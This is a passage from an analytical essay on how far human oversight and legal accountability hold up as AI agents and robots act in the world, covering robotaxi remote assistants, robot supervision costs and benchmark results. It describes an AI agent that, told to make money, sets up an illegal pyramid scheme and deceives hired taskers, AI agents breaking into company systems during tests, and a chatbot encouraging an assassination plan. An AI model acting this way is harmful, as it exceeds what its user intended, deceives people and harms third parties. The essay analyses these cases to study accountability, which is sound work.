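Krook argues that this rule can fail when an AI agent does the arranging. He imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online, some to register a company and others to organise its meetings. The user never intended a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The hired people, whom Krook calls taskers, may each have seen only a lawful errand. The search for a guilty mind then leads to the AI agent, which is not a legal person and can't have criminal intent, so possibly nobody is guilty even though many people took part.

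AI agents can already act physically without robots by hiring people through sites such as RentAHuman. Krook criticises earlier researchers for assuming that physical crimes by AI would have to wait for advanced robotics. If he is right, the gap in criminal guilt would exist before robots replaced the hired people.

Someone in the chain can still be guilty if they know enough about the crime. Krook considers the legal position straightforward when a user orders the crime, because the user is guilty however many agents and helpers stand in between. A helper who suspects the truth and avoids asking may count as wilfully ignorant, which can be enough for guilt. A machine's encouragement does not protect someone who fully understands the crime. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". He broke into royal grounds with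 a crossbow in 2021, and an English court later sentenced him. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

Krook's summary figures make the problem look larger than it is. He describes five scenarios, each with four parties: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker. Of the 20 results, he counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. Each result covers only one party, so the nine don't represent crimes for which nobody is liable. Five of the 20 also concern the AI agent, which current law could never convict.

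The claim that nobody could foresee the crime will also become harder to defend. Krook notes that courts judge negligence partly by what an ordinary person would know, and that public knowledge of AI agents' failures will grow as more failures come to light. Since AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, a developer can hardly be surprised if an agent with a loosely worded goal breaks the law. That makes negligence easier to prove, although it would not show that the developer intended the crime.

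The case is harder for the police when the user hides behind a false identity. The tasker may then be the only human anyone can find, and Krook expects investigators to have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible. The tasker would become a moral crumple zone while knowing even less about the system than Vasquez did. One of Krook's proposed reforms, strict liability for users and taskers when the risk is common knowledge, could make this more likely because it would allow them to be punished without proof that they knew about the crime. Strict liability might make taskers ask more questions before accepting an errand, but they would still be liable if the AI agent lied to them.

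### When a person's presence helps

Accountability includes explanation, sanction, repair and deterrence, and a human in the chain does not contribute equally to all of them.

Even an innocent person can help explain what happened. A tasker, for example, can show the police the messages that came with the job. Krook points out that an agent might have told the tasker what its user wanted and how it had decided to depart from those instructions, which would be valuable evidence if the user had disappeared.

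Sanctions are fair only if the person knew or should have known what was happening, and could have acted differently. The lorry driver who understands that the drums contain waste to be dumped in the river meets this test, but the loader who is told only that a lorry needs filling does not. Vasquez arguably met it in part, which is why it seems fair to blame her but wrong to blame only her.

The company that built or ran the machine is usually a better source of compensation than the human closest to the harm. It is more likely to have the money or the insurance, whereas someone who runs errands for a few dollars can't cover the cost of a broken wrist, let alone a death. The company can also still be sued when there is no longer a human in the vehicle.

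Punishing an individual deters others only from mistakes they can avoid. Vasquez's conviction may persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away. But it gives a company little reason to put a second person back in the car, and may give the company a reason to keep one person there to take the blame.

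## What a robot body changes, and how far robots now act alone

Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and a company whose cars drive themselves reliably needs nobody at the wheel. According to Premise 4, which generalises from cases like this, capable robots make people unnecessary, and cost and speed favour removing them. To test this premise, we need to know what a person can still usefully check once an AI system has a body, and how much work robots already do with nobody there.

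Human oversight of software relies on the software being able to wait. A program that needs permission to delete a file can pause until Monday, and the file will still be there. But the people and objects around a robot keep moving while it waits for permission.

### Waiting for approval

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time. The paper calls this a technical feat, but the robot still makes 100 errors a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

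One remedy would be for a person to approve every movement. If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and each approval takes five seconds, approving them all would take almost 14 hours. Two people working eight-hour shifts could just about manage this if they did nothing else. The robot would stand still during those 14 hours, so even if it worked around the clock, it would have less than four seconds for each movement.

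Late in a session, the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the 14 hours of attention would prevent only five of the 100 errors. The true figure could be lower, because a bad movement is often harder to spot than a bad command. A picture of a gripper next to a cup may not show that the grip is a centimetre too high.

The owner could ask the person to approve whole tasks instead. At an average of 20 movements per task, the robot does 500 tasks a day, which take about 42 minutes to approve. But the person sees only "unload the dishwasher", not the movement that will chip a plate. If errors occur independently, about 90 of the 500 approved tasks will contain at least one error. Most errors will be trivial, such as a dropped sock, but the person can't tell beforehand which will be serious.

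If a remote person takes ten seconds to see a problem, understand it and respond, a car travelling at 13 metres a second (about 47 km/h) covers 130 metres in that time. If a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead, the car reaches the child in just over two seconds. A driver in the car who brakes after one second has travelled 13 metres and can probably stop in the remaining 17 if the road is dry. The remote person can't stop the car in time, however attentive they are. Even if they responded in five seconds, the car would already have travelled 65 metres.

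A person supervising a driverless car remotely can help once it has stopped, for instance by telling it which lane to take around roadworks, but cannot intervene when a child appears in front of the moving car. A company can therefore truthfully state that a human oversees all its cars, even though no human could prevent the accidents that people worry about most.

### No undo button, and no safe way to freeze

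Ordinary physical actions often can't be reversed. A care robot can't take back a tablet that the wrong patient has swallowed, and a gardening robot can't reattach a branch it has cut off. Engineers can rehearse such actions in a simulator, but it only approximates friction, lighting and human behaviour, so the results are only estimates of how the robot will perform in the real world. The robot's log is also limited because it records what the sensors registered, which may differ from what was there. In the chemical warehouse, the log could show that bay 14 was empty when the robot arrived even if it wasn't.

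Stopping a robot can also be dangerous, whereas a program that freezes usually does no further harm. A drone whose motors stop in flight falls on whatever is underneath. A two-legged robot that loses power may topple onto the person it was helping, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil keeps holding it. The safe response depends on the situation. A drone should land, a robot holding a hot pan should put it down, and a self-driving car should pull over before it stops.

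If a person refuses to move a drum, it stays on the floor, but a supervisor who presses "stop" while a robot is moving relies on the robot, or on engineers who planned for the emergency, to find a safe way of stopping. If the robot needed stopping because it misjudged the scene, the same mistake may lead it to choose the wrong way to stop. Knowing this, supervisors may also hesitate, since they could be blamed for a fall caused by stopping the robot as well as for a collision they failed to prevent.

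A camera image also doesn't always show whether a robot should stop. Someone giving CPR may press hard enough to break a rib, and the same force would be an assault on a person who didn't need it. A nurse in the room can ask what is going on and whether the patient agreed, but a supervisor watching twenty video feeds may see only a machine pressing on somebody's chest.

Copies of one model can also fail together, just as they can refuse together, so a staffing level that is adequate on an average day can be far too low when the robots share a problem. Suppose a supervisor looks after twenty robots, each of which needs two minutes of help an hour. The requests take up 40 minutes of each hour, which is manageable if they are spread out. If low winter sun dazzles all twenty cameras at once, the last robot waits 38 minutes for help.

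Running several different models would only partly solve this. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese article on a simulated robot competition, reports that four leading language models all scored worse with image noise and a partly blocked lens. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell almost four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's. These drops show that the models share the weakness to different degrees, but not how serious it is, because the article gives no clear scale for them.

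### What robots could do in November 2026

On 10 November, Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calling it the company's most capable so far. Its most prominent test was on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apptronik's humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers for the line. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the overall job.

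The robots did this autonomously, but the trial is a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, points out that DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. Without those figures, a factory manager can't judge from the 96% whether the robots could be left alone. If the 96% is a rate per bracket, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets in a shift would leave 40 for somebody to fix.

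The model's results on other tasks vary widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, compares it with an earlier model. The success rate rose from 0 to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A person would still have to finish the sweeping after almost half of the robot's attempts.

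General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing and running code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. The testers then scored it on ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

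The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model could walk the robot to its destination. But the nine models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine. Laundry is harder to handle than an abacus because it changes shape when a robot picks it up.

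What a language model can do with a robot also depends on how the two are connected. In tests of earlier models, Anthropic found that the models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. A language model can therefore take over part of a human supervisor's job before it can do the physical work unaided.

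On real robots, the top language model still fully completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing charges, which would pay a person earning $20 an hour for almost six hours of work.

None of these figures measures how often a robot succeeds in real homes it has never entered, which is what a buyer of a home robot would most want to know. Artificial Analysis came closest by changing the room every time, but the rooms were simulated. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, warns that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do under ideal conditions. A real home has children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects.

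### Demonstrations and unattended work

Many robots already work without direct human supervision. Rachman and colleagues estimate that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, and most repeat a single task such as spray-painting cars. Robots also move goods around warehouses, vacuum floors and drive taxis, and robot dogs are starting to inspect oil refineries. In these jobs, either the task is narrow or the operator has spent years preparing the robot for its surroundings.

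Humanoids are much rarer, but their numbers are growing quickly. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Even after that 33-fold increase, the year's shipments would equal less than 2% of the industrial robots in use. Shipments also don't measure unattended work, because a humanoid can end up on a stage, in a research laboratory or on a factory floor with an engineer next to it.

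Health care offers a more systematic comparison of robots with other AI systems. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a review that appeared ahead of publication in November 2026, classifies 93 systems for monitoring or helping patients at a distance. Some only analysed, alerted and recommended, while others went further and proposed, prepared, triggered or carried out an action. Nine of the 16 systems with a physical robot (56%) were in the second group, compared with 13 of the 77 others (17%). The odds of being in that group were about six times as high for robots, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002).

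The result seems to support premise 4, but it doesn't show that robots had removed people. Six of the nine robots still needed a human to authorise or supervise the action. Only three of the 16 acted without immediate human confirmation, compared with five of the 77 other systems, and chance could easily produce that gap in such small samples. The researchers included robots only if they belonged to a wider system of monitoring, decision-making or care, and they caution against generalising from these to all healthcare robots.

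None of the 16 robots had reached sustained use in ordinary care. Only four of the 93 systems had, and in all four, humans decided whether to act. Ragusa and colleagues suggest that such systems may be easier to adopt because a person makes the final decision. They contrast these systems with ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults that companies and public services already use. ElliQ starts conversations and gives reminders on its own, but it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. Robots in this field have gained independence in tasks where a mistake does little damage, and people still make the riskier decisions.

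### Why people may stay for years

Hands are one obstacle. Rachman and colleagues write that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human ones. In the competition that 新智元 describes, language models beat a specialised robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at general manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it with both hands after somebody told it to use the handles. As long as robots need such hints, a person has to be available to give them.

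Reliability is harder to improve than the success rates suggest, because each further gain requires the robot to handle many more rare situations. The robot with 10,000 movements a day would need to be 99.99% reliable to make only one error a day. Its developers would then have to find problems that each occur once in thousands of movements. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI, is quoted by Koetsier and thinks robots have to learn from every unexpected failure. Self-driving car companies spent over a decade and billions of dollars building a system for this, and Cass estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind. His company would benefit if robot makers spent more on data, but the history of self-driving cars supports his point.

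People also have to charge robots, clean them, repair them and pick them up when they fall over. *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?*, an article by Samuel Greengard quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, describes robot trials in Japanese care facilities. Staff had to tend to the robots as well as the patients, which increased their workload, and they typically stopped using the robots within a few days.

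### Why people may go sooner than expected

Robots have recently improved much faster than before. Playground measures progress by the odds that the best current system outscores a model from October 2024 on the same benchmark. For two years, those odds doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and they now stand at around 100 to 1. These odds measure how often the best system outscores the older model, not how many more tasks it completes. On five long-running benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

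Playground projects that if the pace since September continues for another year, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. If progress returns to its two-year pace, the system will complete only about a quarter. The faster projection rests on less than three months of data, and much of the jump came from two models released within eight days of each other, so it would be unwise to plan a factory around it. Assuming that the slower trend will return would be equally unwise, because the people closest to the field have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

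Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast of when robots will be part of daily life. Rachman and colleagues quote him as saying that three years ago he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime", and two years ago maybe ten years. Now he thinks it will take between five and ten. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenges for robots says he "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots learned both from video of people operating them by remote control. However, a robot that has practised a task hundreds of times may still fail in a kitchen it has never seen.

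AI systems could also come to act on the physical world without a person in between using robots that already exist. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, argues that AI agents may soon be able to control any robot with an internet connection, as they already can with many digital tools. The essay concedes that such agents are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robot software. But a warehouse could connect an agent to the machines it already owns much faster than it could buy and install a fleet of humanoids.

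Both cases can be right about different jobs. Sorting brackets on a production line is a narrow task in a place the owner can rearrange to suit the robot, and such tasks may need no people within a few years. Helping a frail person out of the bath combines the things robots still do badly, and a mistake could kill. Even under Playground's faster projection, robots would leave one in ten of the hardest tasks unfinished, and somebody would have to notice and deal with each failure. Premise 4 is therefore already true of some jobs and will probably become true of others one at a time, rather than all at once when somebody builds a sufficiently capable robot.

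### What a supervisor costs

An owner who buys a robot to save on wages still pays for whoever watches it. If a supervisor earns $20 an hour, the cost per robot depends on how many robots that person supervises:

| Robots per supervisor | Supervision cost per robot, per hour | Attention available per robot, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | 60 minutes |
| 2 | $10.00 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | $4.00 | 12 minutes |
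| 20 | $1.00 | 3 minutes |
| 40 | $0.50 | 1.5 minutes |

With one supervisor per robot, the owner saves nothing unless the robot works faster or better than a person, and still has to pay for the robot. If a supervisor costs $20 an hour, going from one robot per supervisor to five saves $16 an hour for each robot, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 50 cents. Wages therefore give owners a strong reason to assign many robots to each supervisor, but little reason to remove supervision entirely.

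But spreading supervision thinly may remove most of the human check even while a supervisor is still employed. Someone with three minutes an hour for each robot can't watch it work and can only respond when it requests help. This is useful if the robot detects a problem. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that monitors live video to catch failures during a task, which should make more of these requests possible. Relying on requests doesn't help when the robot is confidently wrong, as it would be if it identified a bay containing acid as empty.

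Better safety scores will also make supervisors look less necessary. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind released a test of several hundred harmful requests that look like ordinary ones. According to 凤凰网, the model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. An owner could reasonably ask why they should pay a person to catch the remaining 0.5%. However, Argon is not the model that moved the robots' arms at Mercedes-Benz, and the test doesn't measure how often a robot misjudges a harmless request.

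Removing human approval saves time as well as wages. If the robot with 10,000 movements a day no longer has to wait for approval, its owner gets back 14 hours of the supervisors' time and 14 hours of the robot's. The staff in the Japanese care facilities, who found supervision too much work, could give up the robots and return to caring for patients by hand. But an owner who has already paid for a fleet and dismissed the workers it replaced will find it easier to give up the supervision than the robots, because every hour of supervision uses labour the robots were meant to save.

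## The remote operators behind robotaxis and home robots

Robotaxi companies have removed the driver but employ people to help the car remotely. These workers are the best evidence against the argument that robots remove the human, because even the companies that have gone furthest with driverless machines still pay for human judgement. The strength of this evidence depends on what the workers can see and do, and on who is responsible for their mistakes.

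Much of the detail became public in 2026, after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies about their remote staff. All seven replied by letter, including Waymo, Tesla and the driverless truck company Aurora (2026).

### From a question to a movement

At Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, the driving software requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation. According to Waymo's letter, the request goes to a pool of remote assistance agents, and the system matches it with a free agent trained for that kind of request. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software then uses or rejects the answer. The exchange typically takes seconds, after which the agent returns to the pool and may next help a different car.

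Waymo's software keeps driving while it waits for an agent to answer, and Waymo writes that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before the answer arrives. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car usually stops or slows down first, then sends the agent a proposed plan to approve or change. Agents may approve these plans uncritically, as overseers often do with a machine's suggestions. If nobody replies to an Aurora truck, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

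Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, distinguishes two jobs in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. A supervisor has to notice problems and step in, while a decider only answers the machine's questions. Koopman considers the main difference to be whether the person has to watch the machine. Waymo's agents are mostly deciders. They don't watch the cars, and they are involved in a journey only while answering a question. If the software mistakes a child for a plastic bag with high confidence, it won't send a question, so no agent will be alerted to the child.

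Waymo acknowledges that its cars' requests to remote agents are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. The agents are also badly placed to refuse a harmful job, because someone who spends ten seconds helping with a blocked lane has little reason to wonder why the car is making the trip.

### How many people a fleet needs

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, or for fewer if some are parked or charging. Roughly half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, the police and towing.

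Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week at the time. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. If the average ride lasted 20 minutes, taxi drivers would need more than 130,000 hours for the same rides, not counting time between passengers. On these assumptions, helping Waymo's cars remotely takes less than a tenth of the labour of driving taxis. Waymo also relies on mechanics, cleaners and other local workers, although taxis need cleaning and repairs too.

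The letters show that the companies set different limits on what remote staff can do:

| Company | Where the remote staff work | The most they can do to move a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Suggest a path; a US team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but has done so only in training |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Take direct control, at up to 10 mph |
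| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Give information or advice |

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, is the exception. Its staff wait for requests, as Waymo's do, and can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort they can drive it themselves, but only if it is almost stationary when they take over. Tesla's letter doesn't give the number of staff, so there is no ratio to compare with Waymo's.

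Some Chinese companies seem to involve people more continuously. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* refers to Chinese robotaxi companies whose remote monitors each watch several cars. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Junko Yoshida, a journalist who works with Koopman, mentions reports that some of these monitors also drive cars remotely, but names no company. A monitor might notice a danger that the software has missed, which a Waymo agent cannot do, but would have to divide their attention among several cars.

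It is harder to tell whether the number of people per robotaxi is still falling. Waymo writes that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it withheld the figures as trade secrets. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo's claim is plausible because every request costs it money, but total staffing could still grow. If requests per mile halved while the fleet drove three times as far, agents would get 50% more requests.

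At Motional, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. These shares don't show how far the total number of interactions has fallen, but they suggest that developers fix the common problems first and leave the odd ones to people. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, mocks the industry for expecting remote assistants to disappear "any month now", as it did a year earlier. The evidence is consistent with a small and probably shrinking number of people per car, but there is no sign yet of a fleet that needs none.

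Robotaxis partly confirm premise 4, that capable robots make people unnecessary. They have made most driving labour unnecessary, but their software still depends on remote operators, whose answers can move a two-tonne car.

### How a driver becomes an assistant

Koopman argues that companies can keep a human in control of a machine's movements while denying that the human is responsible for them. He imagines a shuttle that steers itself along a fixed route, like a streetcar, so that the only driving left is to stop and go at traffic lights. Then he changes the arrangement a little at a time:

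1. A driver sits in the shuttle with an accelerator and a brake, mistakes a red light for a green one, sets off and hits someone. The driver is responsible, and the victim can sue the driver's employer.
2. The driver moves to a remote office, with a video feed and realistic controls.
3. Two buttons on a touchscreen, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. Software takes over the stopping and going, while the remote driver watches and corrects its mistakes.
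5. When the software is unsure about a light, it also stops the shuttle and displays the question "Is this light green or red?" The driver presses a button to answer.
6. The software becomes so reliable that nobody has to watch all the time. Operators in a call centre connect to a shuttle only when the question appears. Their answer is one input among many to a machine-learning system, but pressing "go" is virtually certain to move the shuttle.
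7. The company renames the operators "remote assistants" and announces that they give advice and do not directly control the vehicle.

In the last step, the technology is unchanged, and the same person still presses the button at the red light before the shuttle hits the victim. But the company now maintains that only the machine was driving, so no human had a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. Koopman calls this laundering because a human mistake goes into the AI system and comes out as something no person is accountable for.

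The renaming is the weakest basis for separating remote operators from drivers, but a defender of the industry could separate them by who has to notice a problem. The driver who watches the shuttle has to notice a red light that the software missed, while the call-centre operator doesn't, and nobody could fairly blame the operator for a crash if the system never sent them a question. Koopman accepts this in his account of human roles, which limits a decider's responsibility to the particular decision or approval. The human's duty therefore shrinks as the software improves, but somebody who answers a question about a traffic light still has a duty to look at the light.

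The argument also assumes that "go" is virtually certain to move the shuttle. If a real robotaxi often overrode its assistants, they would be more like advisers than drivers.

### A red light and a school bus

Two incidents show that a remote operator's wrong answer can go uncaught. Koopman quotes a Forbes article about the first, based on Waymo's own account. In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command. A moped rider, presumably reacting to the car, lost control, fell and slid. The rider did not hit the car, and there were no reports of injuries.

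The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the second incident and has published preliminary findings, which may change. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus.

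An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

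The software acted as the circuit breaker by stopping the car, which is usually the human's role, and a human's answer then set it moving again. This doesn't show that the car would be safer without remote help, since one bad answer is no measure of how often agents give good ones. Nor does it show that ordinary drivers do better, because five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were other passenger cars.

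Waymo's software had also made this kind of mistake before. The company recalled its vehicles in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. A software update can make a car stop for buses more reliably, but it can't by itself ensure that a remote agent looking at a bus will see its signals.

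Markey's office suggests that the agent might have lacked an American driving licence or received outdated images over a slow connection. Both explanations look weak, because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the bus was still displaying its signals when the car moved off. Moving all remote work to the United States might make staff easier to regulate, but that alone would not have prevented this incident.

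### Whether advice counts as driving

The industry bases its reply on SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International that defines levels of driving automation. The standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle, and remote driving as that person performing the driving task, perhaps with a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4, which means they handle all the driving within set conditions and need no human to take over. On this view, the software was still driving when the Austin agent supplied it with a fact.

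A remote driver has to react continuously, so a delay of a few tenths of a second can be dangerous. A remote assistant can take several seconds, as long as the vehicle stays safe in the meantime. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance program. According to Waymo, the auditors examined whether the agents' work counted as assistance or driving, and found that the program followed the industry's guidance.

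The companies also say that their vehicles can reject bad advice. Waymo's letter links to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Motional reports no crashes or near misses that remote assistance contributed to. Waymo also reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If that figure is right, the combination of software and remote staff may be much safer than the drivers it replaces, even though it sometimes fails.

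But the vehicle can reject only advice that conflicts with its own information. It can refuse a path through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. If it asked about a school bus because its own reading of the bus was uncertain, it can't check the answer in the same way. The veto therefore works better against bad suggestions about where to go than against wrong answers about what is there. In both of Koopman's incidents, a signal should have kept the car where it was.

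Koopman also objects to J3016 more generally, because safety is outside its scope and its writers did not have legal duties of care in mind. He disputes guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task. He argues that recognising an object or reading a traffic light is part of driving, so a person who does it has a role in safety even if software does the rest.

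Remote staff also make decisions after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The student had already walked away from the car. Koopman notes that in other collisions somebody might be trapped under a vehicle whose sensors can't detect them, and an agent who tells it to move could make the injury much worse.

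Waymo's software often sends a question to a remote agent early and settles it alone before the reply comes. The request is a sensible precaution, but in those cases the agent has no effect on the car. Koopman therefore goes slightly too far when he argues that an answer must affect the vehicle's behaviour because there would otherwise be no point in asking for it. The important figure is how often an answer changes what a vehicle does, which Markey asked the companies for and they did not provide.

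The dispute is likely to spread beyond cars. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) recommends using automation levels like those in J3016 for surgical robots, warehouse machines and other physical AI, partly because a system's level affects how developers and operators share responsibility. Koopman imagines a remote operator sending a dangerous input to a partly automated robot while a surgeon is working with it. If the hospital or the manufacturer could reply that the robot arm's AI was responsible, the patient would be in the same position as the person hit by the shuttle.

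### What an injured person would have to prove

Suppose the moped rider had broken a leg. If a taxi driver had run the light, the rider could have sued for negligence and would have needed to show that the driver failed to take reasonable care. Running a red light is strong evidence of that. If nobody was driving, Koopman argues, the rider would have to bring a product liability claim and show that the car was defective. The rider would then have to pay experts to examine complicated software that the company knows far more about.

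Yoshida describes how the victim's claim could then fail even though everyone agrees on what happened. The company denies that the assistant had any role in safety, so there is no negligent person. The victim's experts find no fault in the software, because it followed the answer as its developers intended. The victim might get nothing from either kind of claim, even though a human mistake caused the injury.

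This is a prediction, and Koopman says he is not a lawyer. A company's choice of job title does not bind a court. Air traffic controllers don't fly planes, yet American courts have held the government liable for their negligence. A victim could also argue that the company itself was negligent in how it trained its assistants or designed their screens. Neither incident led to a reported injury, so they don't test the prediction. But even if victims could eventually win, many may accept less or give up because the case would take longer and cost more.

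Explanation and sanctions, two other parts of accountability, have survived better than repair. The NTSB could reconstruct the Austin incident down to the agent's one-word answer, partly because companies log these exchanges. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. It also gives 45% of its agents a random drug and alcohol test every three months. Yoshida reports that Koopman asked why companies screen their assistants so carefully if the assistants have nothing to do with safety.

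Public sanctions are harder to apply at a distance. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, asks whether the police could give a remote operator a sobriety test, and whether holding an operator abroad accountable would require extradition. An agent in the Philippines who answers questions while drunk might lose the job, but an American prosecutor would struggle to prosecute that agent as one did the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash.

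The captain of the USS John McCain faced prosecution for a collision he could no longer stop, whereas a remote assistant can set a car in motion and may not have to answer to the person it hits. A human can therefore help cause a harm even when neither that person nor their employer can be held liable. Premise 3, that having people involved means someone can be held accountable, holds only if a court will treat the person's decision as a decision.

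Koopman would hold the remote assistant and the employer accountable wherever a human operator would be, but only as far as they avoidably contributed to the harm. He thinks the companies should then divide the cost among themselves, so that the victim doesn't have to find out whether a person or a program made the mistake. Without the limit to avoidable mistakes, a company could turn its assistants into a moral crumple zone, for instance by giving them three seconds to judge a blurred image. Yoshida explains in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that legislators could also settle who is accountable by naming the remote human as the vehicle's operator, which would let courts apply familiar rules for drivers and their employers.

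### When a person steers the home robot

Home robots can depend even more heavily on remote people. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it told buyers they could book an employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. In Koopman's terms, an employee who moves the robot's arms is an operator rather than a decider. This operator still provides much of what a human executor does. They can refuse to mix bleach with acid, for example, and can see a child come into the kitchen if the child is in view of the cameras.

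One operator can steer only one robot at a time, so remote steering makes commercial sense mainly as a temporary measure. Developers can also train the robot's model on recordings of the sessions, which helps make later sessions unnecessary. A company that succeeds will probably move its staff, like Koopman's shuttle driver, from steering the robot to watching it, and then to answering its queries.

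The visitor who fell when a home robot pulled away the rug would be in a different legal position at each stage. If an employee had been steering, the visitor could blame the employee for carelessness and sue the employer. If the robot had sent an employee a picture of the hall with the question "Is this rug clear?" and the employee had wrongly answered yes, the company could reply that its staff only give advice. If the robot had acted without human input, the visitor could blame only the product and the company's decision to sell it. The visitor would need the company's log to find out which of these had happened.

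## Soldiers, police and workers as a check on power

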